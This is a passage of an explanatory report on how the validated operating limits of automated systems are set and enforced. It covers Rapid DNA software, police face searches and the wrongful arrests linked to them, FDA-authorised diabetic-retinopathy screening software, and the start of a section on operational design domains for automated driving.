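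Pressure to widen the range further is likely. Cybergenetics (2026), the maker of TrueAllele, has presented its software for interpreting DNA evidence alongside work on RapidINTEL Plus at Louisiana's state crime laboratory. SWGDAM's guidance already provides for a fully automated system. If the FBI approves one, single-person crime-scene profiles with no quality flags will no longer need an analyst. Software would then decide whether a sample came from one person, a judgment the Dutch machine got wrong four times. To justify that step, researchers would need to test many mixtures in which one person left very little DNA and count how often the software fails to flag them.

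## Police face searches and the quality of submitted images

The FBI decided which crime-scene samples suited Rapid DNA machines before it let the results into its database. But police can usually run a face search on any picture that contains a face, and most rules cover only what officers may do with the result. Lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) know of 15 people whom US police wrongly arrested after an incorrect search result, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026).

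### From a photograph to a list of candidates

Police submit a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. Software finds the face in it, may resize or enhance it, and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. The software compares this template with those of pictures in a database, such as mugshots or driving-licence photographs, and gives each pair a similarity score. The people with the highest scores make up the candidate list. Someone then reviews the list and decides whether to pass a name to the investigators.

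In the UK, the images police submit for face searches come from security cameras, phones and social media. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes a search of the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The system lists the most similar images, and an operator verifies a match before investigating officers see it.

A similarity score measures how close two templates are. Some systems give it as a percentage and others as a number up to 1,000, and developers calculate it in different ways. A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the pictures show the same person.

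### When everyone on the list is innocent

In a list of ten different candidates, at least nine are the wrong person, and all ten are wrong if the culprit isn't in the database. Closed-set firearms tests always included the right gun, so they couldn't reveal this problem.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches on a system that always returns a list of candidates, and the culprit is in the database in 600 of them. With clear probe images, the system ranks the culprit first in 95% of those 600 searches. The top candidate is then the culprit in 570 searches and an innocent person in the other 430. With poor images, the system might rank the culprit first in only half of those 600, which makes 700 of the 1,000 top candidates innocent. Better images greatly reduce the number of innocent top candidates, but the top candidate will still be innocent in the 400 searches where the culprit isn't in the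 database.

A match threshold can help with those, because the system then returns only candidates who score above it, and may return nobody. Whether it returns an innocent person depends on the threshold and the size of the database. If a fraction f of comparisons between different people score above the threshold, and the database holds N people, the chance of at least one false candidate is 1 − (1 − f)^N. This formula makes the simplifying assumption that the comparisons are independent.

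| Comparisons of different people that pass the threshold | 10,000 people | 1 million people | 16.5 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 15% |

A threshold that works well for a watchlist of 10,000 people can be useless for a national database. Larger databases also contain closer lookalikes, which makes the reviewer's task harder. The ACLU of Florida puts the average error rate of professional facial examiners on simulated search tasks at about 30%.

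Raising the threshold makes the system miss more culprits. This effect is probably largest for poor images, because blur and shadow tend to lower the score even when both pictures show the same person. A police force that wants leads from poor images therefore has a reason to keep its threshold low, but the system then returns more innocent people as possible matches.

### Mugshots, webcams and security cameras

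NIST runs the best-known public tests of face-search algorithms. Developers submit software, and NIST measures how often it misses a person who is in the database and how often it returns a candidate for someone who isn't. Most of the images are mugshots, photographs from visa applications and border crossings, and lower-quality webcam pictures. In NIST's 2018 evaluation, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% in 2014. Algorithms have improved since then.

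These are very good results, but they mainly cover people who posed for official photographs. Security cameras often film from the ceiling, with the person moving, some distance away and badly lit. The ACLU of Florida says that searches are made less reliable by conditions such as low resolution, poor lighting, a face turned from the camera, shadows and partial obstruction, and that combinations of these reduce reliability further.

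Webcam pictures resemble security-camera stills more than mugshots do, though the subject is usually near the camera and facing it. NIST has also tested smaller sets of less controlled pictures, including faces from surveillance-style video. Those results cover only some of the cameras, distances and disguises in police work. Each result also applies only to the algorithm tested, so a police force with an older product can't assume it has the error rate of the best one.

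The subject's appearance also affects accuracy. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), software in NIST's 2019 tests misidentified Black and Asian faces at 10 to 100 times the rate for white faces. That software is now seven years old, but the results still show that an average error rate can hide large differences between groups.

### The UK's tests and its inspection

The UK government had the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, test the algorithm in its Police National Database, which is made by the German company Cognitec. At a low match threshold, searches for white people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time. The rate was 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people overall, and 9.9% for Black women. A threshold that seems strict for one group may therefore produce many false matches for another.

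The official summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, says the police are confident that training, processes and operational practices protect the public from this bias. These safeguards rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. The government nevertheless asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces were using the system.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

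Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, gives the main findings of the inspectorate's November 2026 report. Some users had submitted probe images that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence they had to follow up, not evidence. Others made too few enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

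These findings undercut the government's assurance, because human review can protect people from a biased algorithm only if the reviewers know that the result may be wrong. The inspectors say the worst cases are few, but CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) puts the number of police searches at 291,341. If officers relied too heavily on the result in one search in a thousand, that would be about 290 cases.

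The inspectorate may have contributed to the problem of poor images. In 2025, it urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, which are made after an incident, and recommended that they check an investigation's images against the available databases before closing it. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports this advice and more than 250,000 searches in the previous year. A rule to search every image before closing a case, with no minimum quality, makes officers more likely to submit blurred ones.

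Images already in the database can also be poor. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and Scotland's police inspectorate found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low match rate to this. Image quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a search also finds no match when the person has never been in custody. But a validated range for face searches has to cover both the submitted image and the custody image, since a sharp submitted image is of little use if the custody image is poor.

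Scottish police submitted 3,813 probe images to the UK database in 2023–24, while London's Metropolitan Police submitted 31,078, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. The Commissioner wants Police Scotland to write a policy specifically for these searches.

The inspectorate found that the UK has no comprehensive statutory framework for police facial recognition, which makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they need. The government had promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog a week earlier, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The Home Office has also chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national matching service. The test results for Cognitec's algorithm will not apply to Idemia's, which has needed separate tests.

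### A photograph of a screen in Jacksonville Beach

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Dillon sued. The following account comes from his side of the lawsuit, although much of it is quoted from police notes and the warrant application.

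An officer visited the restaurant the next morning and used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the security footage, which added glare and distorted the colours. In the two pictures, the man's face is small, partly in shadow and turned from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that these pictures, or others just as poor, became the probe images, even though the investigating officer had the footage itself.

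A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the sergeant did not mention the quality of the pictures, the number of candidates or the other candidates' scores.

An invented example shows how a score of 93 can be weak evidence of identity even when the likelihood ratio is high. Suppose 60% of comparisons between two pictures of the same person reach that score, while only one in a million comparisons between different people does. The likelihood ratio is then 600,000, but a search of 10 million innocent people would still produce about ten such scores. If the culprit is in the database half the time, he adds an average of 0.3 to that count, so only about 3% of the candidates with a score of 93 or more would be the culprit.

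Nobody can do this calculation properly for Dillon, because nobody has published how often images of different people score 93 or higher when one is a photograph of a screen. It is also unclear which system was used. The original complaint named FACES, a database run by another Florida sheriff that held over 38.5 million images in 2022. The amended complaint, filed a month later, refers only to "an FRT database". A defendant who doesn't know which software was used can't find out which images its developer tested it on.

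The officer then put Dillon's photograph in a line-up with five others and had a colleague show it to the restaurant's manager, who said she was "100%" sure that he was the man. Her answer was weak confirmation of the match, because the software had picked Dillon out of a huge database for his resemblance to the man on camera, while the other five only had to look like Dillon.

The strength of a line-up identification as evidence depends on how police found the suspect. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 70% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time. The identification then has a likelihood ratio of 14. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.4, which makes the identification almost worthless. In more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests, a witness picked the lookalike that the face-search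 software had found.

Other evidence pointed away from Dillon. The manager had described the man as a regular customer. Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county over the three days around the incident. Dillon had told the officer by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the warrant application included none of this.

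The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has had other disputed matches. In 2015, its detectives ran a poor photograph through FACES while investigating a $50 sale of crack cocaine. The software gave a low confidence score, but an analyst told officers that Willie Lynch was the likely seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false. More recently, after an incorrect match, the office had Jalil Richardson extradited from North Carolina over a car theft. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

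### A hood and a surgical mask in St. Louis

In the St. Louis case, a detective investigating an assault on the city's light-rail system had run out of other options. He took a still from a blurry video and used software to compare it with the mugshots of hundreds of thousands of people arrested in the area. A winter hood surrounded the attacker's face, and a surgical mask covered part of it. The software still returned the names and photographs of several people, according to a Washington Post account in the AI Incident Database.

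One of them was Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the scene and no history of violent offences. He spent about 17 months in jail according to CaraComp's *Facial St. Louis Lawsuit* (2026), or about two years according to another account. A judge threw out the witness's identification because officers had not followed proper line-up procedures.

A mask is unusually easy for a clerk or software to detect. If nobody has measured how the system performs on masked and hooded faces, either could have rejected the search. Instead, the software processed the still like any other picture and returned its closest matches.

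Gatlin has since added Amazon Web Services to his lawsuit, arguing that its face-recognition product, Rekognition, was defective. Amazon responds that its terms of service prohibit police from using the product in criminal investigations, according to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026). If so, the limit existed only in a contract and did not stop the search. If courts held developers liable in such cases, developers would have a reason to enforce limits in the software itself.

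### What the Kentucky ruling covers

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A detective ran a picture from the bank's security camera through face-recognition software, which returned two different men, according to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026). One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the other was the owner of a Facebook profile. The detective chose Osorio without explaining why, and police arrested him. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

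Osorio sued, and in November 2026 the federal judge S. Chad Meredith let the case continue. He wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted from Reuters in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they have violated clearly established law.

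This is an early ruling from a single trial court, and the detective denies wrongdoing. It could still influence police because it exposes an individual officer to a lawsuit, which detectives have more reason to worry about than a departmental rule.

The ruling doesn't concern image quality, however. An arrest based only on a match from a perfect passport photograph would fail this test, while one based on a masked face and some weak supporting evidence might pass. The outcome will depend largely on what counts as corroboration. In a brief in a Detroit case, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. If courts accept that argument, a line-up like the one in Jacksonville Beach would add very little to probable cause, the reasonable grounds that police need for an arrest.

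### Would a minimum image quality help?

Software can score a face image on properties such as the number of pixels between the eyes, the angle of the head and the evenness of the lighting. A police force could refuse to search any probe image that scores below a set minimum. Eye-disease screening software already checks image quality before it gives a result.

Image-quality scores are becoming less reliable predictors of whether a face search will succeed. Singal (2026) reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that poor scores did not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency. Newer algorithms can recognise people in images that older ones would have failed to match.

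A fixed minimum for image quality rules out more successful searches as the algorithm improves. Suppose a force receives 1,000 probe images of people who are all in its database, and 300 of the images fall below the minimum. An older algorithm would miss the culprit in 40% of those 300 and a newer one in 6%, so the minimum would prevent 180 identifications with the older algorithm and 282 with the newer one.

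| Algorithm | Images refused | Would have missed the culprit | Would have found the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Newer | 300 | 18 | 282 |

With the newer algorithm, 94% of refusals would stop a search that would have worked. Detectives would notice and have good reason to ask for a lower minimum.

This is a strong objection to using one quality score for every algorithm, but a much weaker argument for having no limit. A matching failure usually means failing to link two pictures of the same person, whereas the people in the wrongful-arrest cases were matched to pictures of someone else. To learn whether a poor image is safe to search, testers also need to run poor images of people who are not in the database and count how often someone innocent scores above the threshold. An algorithm that is good at linking pictures of the same person could still do badly on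 this test.

Reviewers also need a good image, even if the algorithm doesn't. Dillon had a scar running down his forehead to his nose, and a reviewer with a sharp picture could have seen at once whether the man in the restaurant had one. The absence of a scar in a shadowed photograph of a screen would prove little. A sensible minimum standard would therefore require an image good enough for a person to rule a candidate out, as well as for the software to find one.

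Some limits would not need a score. With little effort, a force could require users to submit the original video file instead of a photograph of a screen, and to select a single face. The first rule would have excluded the Jacksonville Beach pictures, if those were what the sergeant searched, and the second would deal with the multi-face images that the UK inspectors found. For masks, hoods and sharp angles, the force could ask the developer for error rates under those conditions and refuse the image if the developer had none.

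### Do officers treat a match as a lead?

Most police forces restrict how a match can be used rather than which images can be submitted. Under a typical rule, a match is only an investigative lead and cannot justify an arrest by itself. The Kentucky League of Cities' model policy for cities (KLC, 2025) says that the face-recognition process does not by itself establish probable cause. Seven US states forbid arrests based solely on a match, according to CaraComp's article on the Kentucky ruling.

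The rule is attractive because it lets police use a poor image to find a suspect and then rely on better evidence, as they might with an anonymous tip. Searching with an image of a masked face might lead them to the right person, and an input limit would prevent that search. If officers always followed up properly, a wrong match would waste some police time and perhaps lead to an unwelcome visit to an innocent person.

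The rule against relying on a face match alone was in force in all three cases. Under Jacksonville Beach's written order, results were "strictly investigative leads". Florence's policy did not allow a match to establish someone's identity on its own. St. Louis warned its officers that results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision.

These cases don't show how often officers break the rule, since the public heard of them only because something went wrong. The UK inspection is better evidence because the inspectors did not start from known wrongful arrests. They found that the rule had failed in some places because investigators had never learned of it. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, adds that police do not log their use of the searches, so people may become suspects without finding out why. Poor records would also make compliance hard to measure.

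Part of the problem is that a rule against arrests based solely on a match lets an officer add a line-up and say the match was not the sole basis, even though the line-up depends entirely on the match. Detroit and Indiana have closed this gap by forbidding arrests based only on a match followed by a photo line-up. Police there need evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, such as phone records or a link to the scene. In Dillon's case, such a rule would have made the licence-plate search decisive instead of optional.

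Jacksonville Beach's order also had no guidance on when or how to assess a probe image, possibly on the assumption that a lead needs no particular accuracy. Officers still have to decide how much effort a lead deserves and how much contrary evidence should make them drop it. They can't do this sensibly if a match from a masked face is presented to them in the same way as one from a clear photograph.

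A judge reviewing a warrant application could catch some of these cases. Meredith saw good reason to think that no one would have issued the warrant for Osorio if the detective had "painted a full picture" of the identification. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Police could be required to attach the probe image, the number of candidates and their scores to the application. The judge would at least see if the face was in shadow or behind a mask, but without error rates for such images, would still have to guess how reliable the match was.

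## Eye-disease screening limited to a named camera and patient group

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. The FDA authorised it only for photographs from one model of camera and for one group of patients. The software also rejects photographs that are too poor to read.

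Diabetic retinopathy causes more than 24,000 people in the United States to lose vision each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR lets staff at a primary care clinic photograph a patient's eyes during an ordinary visit and find out immediately whether the patient should see a specialist.

### The authorisation and the trial behind it

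FDA authorises a device for an intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which the developer offers it. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces FDA's decision summary. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial that supported the decision. The conditions closely follow the trial's design:

| Condition in the authorisation or labelling | What the trial did |
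|---|---|
| Adults with diagnosed diabetes | Enrolled people aged 22 to 84 who met standard criteria for diabetes |
| No earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy | Enrolled only people without one |
| No visual symptoms | Excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters |
| Topcon NW400 camera | Used this model for every image the software read |
| Trained operators | Gave four hours' training to clinic staff who had never photographed eyes |
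| Primary care clinics | Ran at 10 primary care sites |
| Good-quality colour photographs | Required the software's quality check to accept all four images, two per eye |
| Detects only "more than mild" retinopathy | Compared each result with specialists' grading of that condition |

Requiring a named camera is much stricter than requiring a minimum resolution. IDx-DR needs images of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, or one megapixel. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists cameras from Thailand's national screening programme ranging from 2 to 18 megapixels. All of them would probably meet that minimum, but they may differ from the NW400 in contrast, colour or the area of retina they capture.

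Race is not among the conditions, although the trial provided little evidence for some groups. Only 12 of the 819 participants with usable results were Asian, and at the trial's average rate about three of them would have had the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the signs of retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages, are the same in everyone, and that the software has separate detectors for these signs. This is a plausible reason to include groups with few participants in the trial, but for Asian patients the argument relies mostly on biology rather than trial results.

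### What the trial found

Of the 900 people enrolled, 819 had both a result from IDx-DR and a grade from an independent reading centre. The centre found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of those, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Partway through, the trial started recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. After a statistical adjustment for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

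The rules for DNA laboratories let each laboratory set its own required level of performance, but the plan for this trial set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, which the company had discussed with FDA. The trial does not establish that sensitivity meets its target, because the 95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, includes values below 85%. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, which it did.

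An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the lower sensitivity in the trial. In the laboratory study, the experts graded the same images as the software, whereas the trial's reading centre had three-dimensional photographs, taken by professional photographers, that covered more than twice as much of the retina. The trial also included patients as they came, which avoids the bias of a selected set of images. A clinic that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13% in the trial.

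IDx paid for the trial, and its founder led the paper. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied the company access to it and to the results until the data were final. This falls short of PCAST's preference for testers with no stake in the outcome, but the protection was much better than in most of the DNA software studies.

In a smaller study of repeatability, three operators used two NW400 cameras to photograph 24 people ten times each. IDx-DR accepted 235 of the 240 sets of images and, with one exception, gave the same result for every set from the same person.

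### How IDx-DR refuses a photograph

IDx-DR has one algorithm for image quality and another for diagnosis. The quality algorithm checks focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the right part of the retina is in view. If it rejects the images, the operator sees whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient eye drops that widen the pupils and tries up to three more times. If those attempts also fail, the patient gets no diagnosis.

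In the trial, IDx-DR gave a result for 96.1% of the 852 people whose images the reading centre could grade, and no result for the other 33. The 96.1% depends heavily on the retries. Among people who got a result, 64.7% got it at the first attempt and 23.6% needed the drops. Without drops, IDx-DR would have given no result for about 27% of the 852 instead of 4%.

Of the 33 people for whom the system gave no result, ten (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of those who got a result. The groups are too small to show whether this difference is real, but getting no result does not mean that a patient is healthy. FDA's summary warns that someone who gets no result even after drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract, and should see an eye specialist.

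Refusals may also affect some groups more than others. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 people without a usable result but 28% of the rest. In a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand trials, although Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race. The quality algorithm may not be responsible for the gap, because 40 of the 73 lacked a grade from the reading centre.

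The software checks only the photographs. Clinic staff have to check the patient's age, diagnosis, eye history and symptoms.

### Google's system in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists when Google took its retinopathy system there. Nurses had been sending photographs to specialists elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google's software could in principle give an answer in ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics to see how the system worked in practice for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

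The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The researchers likewise found a conflict between the threshold and the quality of images that clinics with few resources could produce.

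Patients whose images failed had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye. Some lost time retaking or editing rejected images. Editing is a particular worry because brightening a dark photograph might get it past a quality check without restoring the missing detail. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

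The software was accurate in a larger study at nine Thai sites. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same patients' images. Specificity was about 95% for both. The study referred 31.5% of its 7,651 patients to a specialist because of signs of disease, ungradable images or poor vision.

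Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of images rejected in Thailand at between 8% and 39%. A range this wide suggests that a developer can't quote one refusal rate for every clinic, even with a fixed threshold. The Hospitalist reports that Temple University researchers found similar variation in Philadelphia, where photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics.

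Human readers also reject images, and they disagree about which ones. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. The paper also cites evidence that half of patients with ungradable images have some significant eye disease, which is why programmes usually refer them. The Thai nurses may often have been right that a particular eye was healthy, but as a group these patients are poor candidates for skipping an examination.

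### Is a refusal worse than an unreliable reading?

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and the software's quality check rejects the images from 200 of them, 60 of whom have the disease. The clinic could refer all 200 to a specialist, or turn off the check and accept whatever the software reports. Nobody knows how accurate the software is on these images, so the table shows two possibilities.

| What happens to the 200 | Journeys to a specialist | People with the disease told they don't have it |
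|---|---|---|
| The clinic refers everyone | 200 | 0 |
| The software reads the images with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity | 66 | 8 |
| The software reads the images with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity | 64 | 24 |

Turning off the check saves about 135 journeys in both cases, but the number of missed patients triples if the software is less accurate. The clinic could not easily notice this, because the number of referrals is almost the same.

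The table assumes that every referred patient sees a specialist, but many don't. In a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, described in Retinal Physician, only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way completed the examination, compared with 100% of those given AI screening at the clinic. If only 22% of the refused patients went to a specialist, the strict check would lead to 13 of the 60 cases being found.

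An unreliable reading could then find more disease than a refusal. This happens when

sensitivity × attendance after a positive result > attendance after a refusal

At 60% sensitivity, attendance after a positive result would have to exceed 37%. That is plausible, since people told they have signs of eye disease have more reason to travel than people told their photograph didn't work. But the 24 people with a false all-clear would be worse off than with no result, because they would have less reason to seek another test.

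I think a strict check is therefore the right default only where refused patients can realistically get another examination. Clinics can also reduce refusals without turning the check off. In the US trial, retries and eye drops produced usable images for most of the patients whose first images failed. Better lighting and more time per patient should help too.

Google changed what happened after the system refused an image. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patients' medical records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel. This kept the threshold for refusal while removing much of the burden on patients, but it took up the time of specialists, who were in short supply in Thailand.

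Before loosening the threshold, the developers can run the software on refused images without showing anyone the results, and compare its answers with the specialists' later findings. This would replace the guesses in the table with measured error rates.

An accurate reading helps only if treatment follows, and Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that patients in poorer countries may have no access to specialist care after a positive result. They also say that some expected benefits, such as better attendance after an immediate result, are implied but unproven.

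### Adding a camera or a group of patients

IDx can't simply add a camera to the label. In the 2018 authorisation, FDA required a protocol identifying which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For such a change, the company must file a new submission, called a 510(k), showing that the changed device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

The amount of new evidence needed depends on the change. For a 2021 clearance of a revised workflow, the company ran a usability study showing that untrained operators could still take good images, and relied on the original trial for evidence of accuracy. A 2022 clearance, summarised in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, kept the same patients and camera, but it still took 269 days, according to 510k Database.

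A different camera required more testing. The company paired a new version, LumineticsGo, with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a new trial at eight primary care sites in 2023, which the company designed with input from the FDA. Developers should extend a system's validated range this way, by testing each new use before it begins.

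Makers of competing systems have had to produce their own evidence. The FDA cleared EyeArt for three named cameras, including the NW400. The makers of a third system, AEYE-DS, ran three pivotal studies with more than 1,200 patients, as Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

Since December 2022, US law has offered a faster route, the predetermined change control plan. The developer describes the changes it plans to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan. Under FDA's guidance, a plan can cover new sources of the same kind of input, which could include another camera, but the device must stay within its intended use.

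Such a plan still requires evidence before each change, but the developer judges whether the results are good enough. This works well if the plan sets a clear test, such as a minimum sensitivity on 200 diseased patients photographed with the new camera. A plan that required only "appropriate validation" would let the company widen its own range with little outside control.

### Doctors can use the device off-label

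These rules restrict the company much more than the doctor. FDA regulates which devices companies may sell and how they may promote them, but the statute does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. A doctor may therefore use IDx-DR, without new testing of the device, on a 19-year-old or on someone already diagnosed with retinopathy, even though the trial included neither. The company may not promote this off-label use, and a doctor who harms a patient may face a malpractice claim.

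There are good reasons for this freedom. Trials often leave out children and people with unusual conditions, and without it these patients would have to wait years for an authorised product. A doctor can weigh the benefits for one patient and explain the uncertainty, and the patient can refuse.

The argument for allowing off-label use is weaker for an autonomous device. Off-label use relies on the doctor's judgement to make up for missing evidence, but IDx-DR is meant for clinics where nobody has the expertise to read a retinal image. Abràmoff and colleagues note that primary care doctors may not feel comfortable evaluating the retina. A doctor who uses the software on a type of patient it wasn't tested on would therefore have trouble recognising a wrong answer.

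Off-label use can also easily erode the limits on a system's use. A doctor may sensibly decide to go outside those limits for one patient, but a clinic that does so every day has adopted a new use without testing it. A clinic could guard against this by setting the software to require the patient's age and eye history before it accepts any images. Doctors could still override a warning that a patient was outside the tested group, but the clinic would have a record of how often they did.

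### Gaps in what other devices' makers report

IDx-DR is unusually well documented. Its public summary gives the patients' age, sex and race, the camera, the operators' training and the number of refusals. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public records of 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% did not report their age. The companies may have given FDA more than they published, but a hospital that lacks these details can't check whether its patients resemble the people tested.

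Developers start from data with similar gaps. Retinal Physician reports that fewer than 20% of public retinal image datasets include patient demographics, and that nearly half of the world's population has no representative imaging data.

This information could matter to a buyer because independent comparisons have found large differences between products. When researchers ran seven retinopathy algorithms on the same images from about 24,000 US veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. In an English test of eight systems on more than 200,000 screening visits, the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. All eight had a CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the European Union.

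Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, warns that a system with a CE mark may not work well on a hospital's own patients and equipment. It advises hospitals to test systems on their own representative data, and to repeat at least part of the testing when the supplier releases an update. DNA laboratories already have to do similar testing through internal validation. A small clinic would struggle to do this, because at the trial's rate of disease it would need more than 800 patients to find 200 cases.

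FDA has also started to look at how devices perform after they go on sale. Crowell & Moring's *FDA seeks input on real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices* describes the agency's September 2025 request for practical ways to measure this performance.

### Generative devices and FDA's discussion paper

IDx-DR takes four photographs and returns one of three answers, whereas generative AI devices can produce free text and may accept a much wider range of inputs. On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate generative AI devices. The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Its 26 questions include some about a "competency-based" approach to evaluating devices before sale, monitoring after sale, and AI agents.

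FDA acknowledges in the paper that its usual method of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may not work for these devices because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026)). The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with competing advice. FDA's existing rules remain in force.

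The difficulty varies among generative devices. Software that drafts a report from a chest X-ray has open-ended outputs, but FDA could still limit it to named X-ray machines and adult patients. Such limits would be much harder to write for a medical chatbot, which accepts anything a patient types.

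## Automated driving limited to named roads, speeds and weather

Limits on automated driving have to cover how a car leaves its permitted conditions as well as when its software may start driving. Eye-screening software can reject a blurred photograph and give no result, but when a car meets fog at motorway speed, its software has to keep driving until someone takes over or the car stops.

### Writing an operational design domain

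The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer designed it to work. A short ODD for an invented motorway system might look like this:

| Condition | Permitted | How the car could check |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Motorways with a central barrier | Satellite position and a map |
| Speed | Up to 90 km/h | Wheel sensors |
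| Weather | Dry or light rain, above 3°C, visibility of at least 200 metres | Thermometer, rain sensor, cameras |
| Light | Day or night, but not with low sun directly ahead | Clock, compass heading, cameras |

"Light rain" would need a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate in millimetres per hour, before a car's software or a regulator could apply it. The conditions also interact, so low sun on a wet road can produce glare that neither would cause alone.

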